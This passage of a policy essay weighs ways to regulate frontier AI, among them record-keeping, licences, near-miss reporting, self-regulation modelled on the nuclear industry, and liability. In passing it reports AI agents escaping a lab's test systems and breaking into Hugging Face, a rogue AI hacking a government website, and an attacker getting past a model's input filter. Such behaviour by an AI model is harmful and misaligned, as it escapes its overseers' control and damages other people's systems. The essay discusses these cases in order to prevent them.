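Casper and colleagues therefore separate rules about what companies may do with AI from rules about how companies work, such as requirements to keep records. Uncertainty can justify postponing a ban, but it is a reason to introduce record-keeping sooner. They list 15 measures of the second kind, including registering frontier models, outside risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers. In February 2025 the EU had nine of them fully in force and the United States had only one, a government AI institute. American states have since added a few.

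Companies might object that such rules are a burden and lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues reply that the biggest developers have already promised to do much of this, and that if lawmakers later go further because of the records, evidence-based policy will be working as it should. A more serious weakness is that records help only if somebody acts on them, and nobody acted on Knight Capital's 97 emails.

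### Licences

Several proposals could take effect before any disaster. The strictest would require a company to get a licence before releasing a model. Russell wants "cast-iron guarantees" against mass harm, according to AFP's *AI risks 'disaster' without 'cast-iron guarantees'* (2025).

According to a calculation reported in The New World, society accepts a one-in-a-million chance of a nuclear meltdown each year and might accept a one-in-100-million chance of extinction from AI. Some chief executives put the actual chance of extinction nearer one in 10, which is 10 million times higher. This comparison may mix an annual risk with a total one. Spread over 20 years, a one-in-10 risk is about 0.5% a year, still some 500,000 times the level society might accept.

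Proving that a model meets such a limit would be very difficult. The world's nuclear reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and five of them melted down, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years, far more frequent than one per million. Newer designs are probably safer, but regulators had licensed some of the five reactors that melted down. Licensing may help mainly by forcing companies to look for ways their products could fail.

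For markets, a regulator could require tests of how thousands of copies of a trading agent behave in a simulated crash. The tests would have to be repeated as the agent spread, because the danger depends on how many firms use it and on those firms' other rules for selling. For cyberattacks, a licensing requirement could keep a model off the market until its safeguards worked, but it would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during OpenAI's own testing.

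A licence also becomes ineffective once anyone can download a model and remove its safeguards. In Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026), Russell suggests building a permanent security lock into chips during production. That might eventually work, but data centres are already full of chips without one.

### Reporting near misses

Nuclear and aviation regulators collect reports of near misses so that they can learn from them without waiting for a disaster. In 2024 a nuclear company in Connecticut had to report that a backup containment system had been out of order for eight hours, even though nothing suggested that the reactor was about to melt down.

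Ortega proposes something similar for AI. Before releasing a frontier model, a company would write a "national security case", which is a structured argument, backed by test results, that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. Any event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident, and the company would have to report it to a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. The agency could coordinate an emergency response, investigate with access to the model, and order every relevant developer to fix the same weakness.

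In Ortega's worked example, a company finds that someone has used its model to write deceptive emails to employees of the electricity grid:

1. The company had claimed that users could not get around the model's safeguards, so this is an incident. It calls the agency six hours later.
2. The agency warns the grid operator and passes details of the attacker to the police.
3. Twenty days later it starts an investigation, and finds a new trick that got past the filter on the model's inputs.
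4. It orders all the companies to test their models against similar tricks.

The power stays on throughout, and the whole industry still learns from the attack.

Companies would be tempted to claim as little as possible, since each claim creates more events they must report. Ortega answers that the agency could check each case before release and insist on broad claims. A bigger gap is that the scheme covers only models already released to the public, so it would have missed the Hugging Face break-in as well. Even if the scheme had covered testing, the reporting deadline would have been counted from when OpenAI traced the alerts to its own agents, eight days after the attack began.

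A 24-hour reporting deadline is also far too slow to stop a flash crash. Reporting would help earlier, by recording near misses such as agents all selling one company's shares on the same misread headline, with the price recovering within minutes. But the AI developer might never know about such an incident, because exchanges and brokers hold the trading records, so financial regulators would have to do part of the reporting.

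### Learning from rivals

In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Bhardwaj writes that the biggest AI companies are "hostages of one another" because one company's recklessness pushes the others to follow. The article offers the nuclear industry as a model for self-regulation. American nuclear utilities set up INPO, their inspection body, only after Three Mile Island, so AI companies would have to set up theirs without first having a disaster of their own. Bhardwaj thinks they have had enough warning, and mentions a rogue AI that hacked a government health website in Australia.

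In a cyber incident, a lab whose agents had escaped could tell its rivals within hours how the agents got out, and the rivals could check their own test systems for the same vulnerability. Trading firms could warn each other that agents built on a particular model tend to sell at the same time, though the firms would be reluctant to reveal their strategies.

Lind observes that successful self-regulation mostly comes from industries that can do the public relatively little harm. INPO is an important exception, but its members had advantages that AI companies lack. Most American utilities in 1979 had a local monopoly, so they lost no customers by admitting a mistake to another utility. They also had a federal regulator that could shut their plants. AI companies compete for the same customers, and a group of them could do little about a member that ignored the group's inspectors unless a regulator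 backed the group.

### Making companies pay

Liability needs no official to predict the disaster, because it makes the company pay for whatever happens. Kierans and colleagues point out that American courts can already find a company negligent for doing what everyone else in its industry does. In a 1932 case, a tugboat's owners were at fault for not giving it a working radio, although few tugs had one, because a radio cost so little compared with the cargo. The judge later expressed the idea as a formula. A company is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs *B* when

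B < pL

where *p* is the chance of an accident that the precaution would prevent and *L* is the loss.

Suppose that better isolation for test computers costs an AI company $2 billion and removes a 1% chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the company should pay for the isolation. But a company worth $100 billion can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is $1 billion, and it saves money by taking the risk. Liability is therefore weakest as a deterrent for the largest disasters, including most of those that would count as an AI Chernobyl.

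American nuclear law requires reactor owners to carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund. It also caps their total liability at around $16 billion, a small fraction of what Chernobyl cost. Compulsory insurance for AI companies would at least give insurers a reason to inspect them before anything went wrong.

Kierans and colleagues would also copy the rule that a nuclear operator is liable for harm that other people cause if its security was inadequate. Under that rule, an AI company would have to pay if criminals stole a badly guarded model and used it to shut down a water plant. Victims of a flash crash would have a harder time getting compensation, because courts generally don't make a company pay strangers for purely financial losses. Investors who lost their savings probably couldn't sue the model's developer unless lawmakers had given them that right beforehand.
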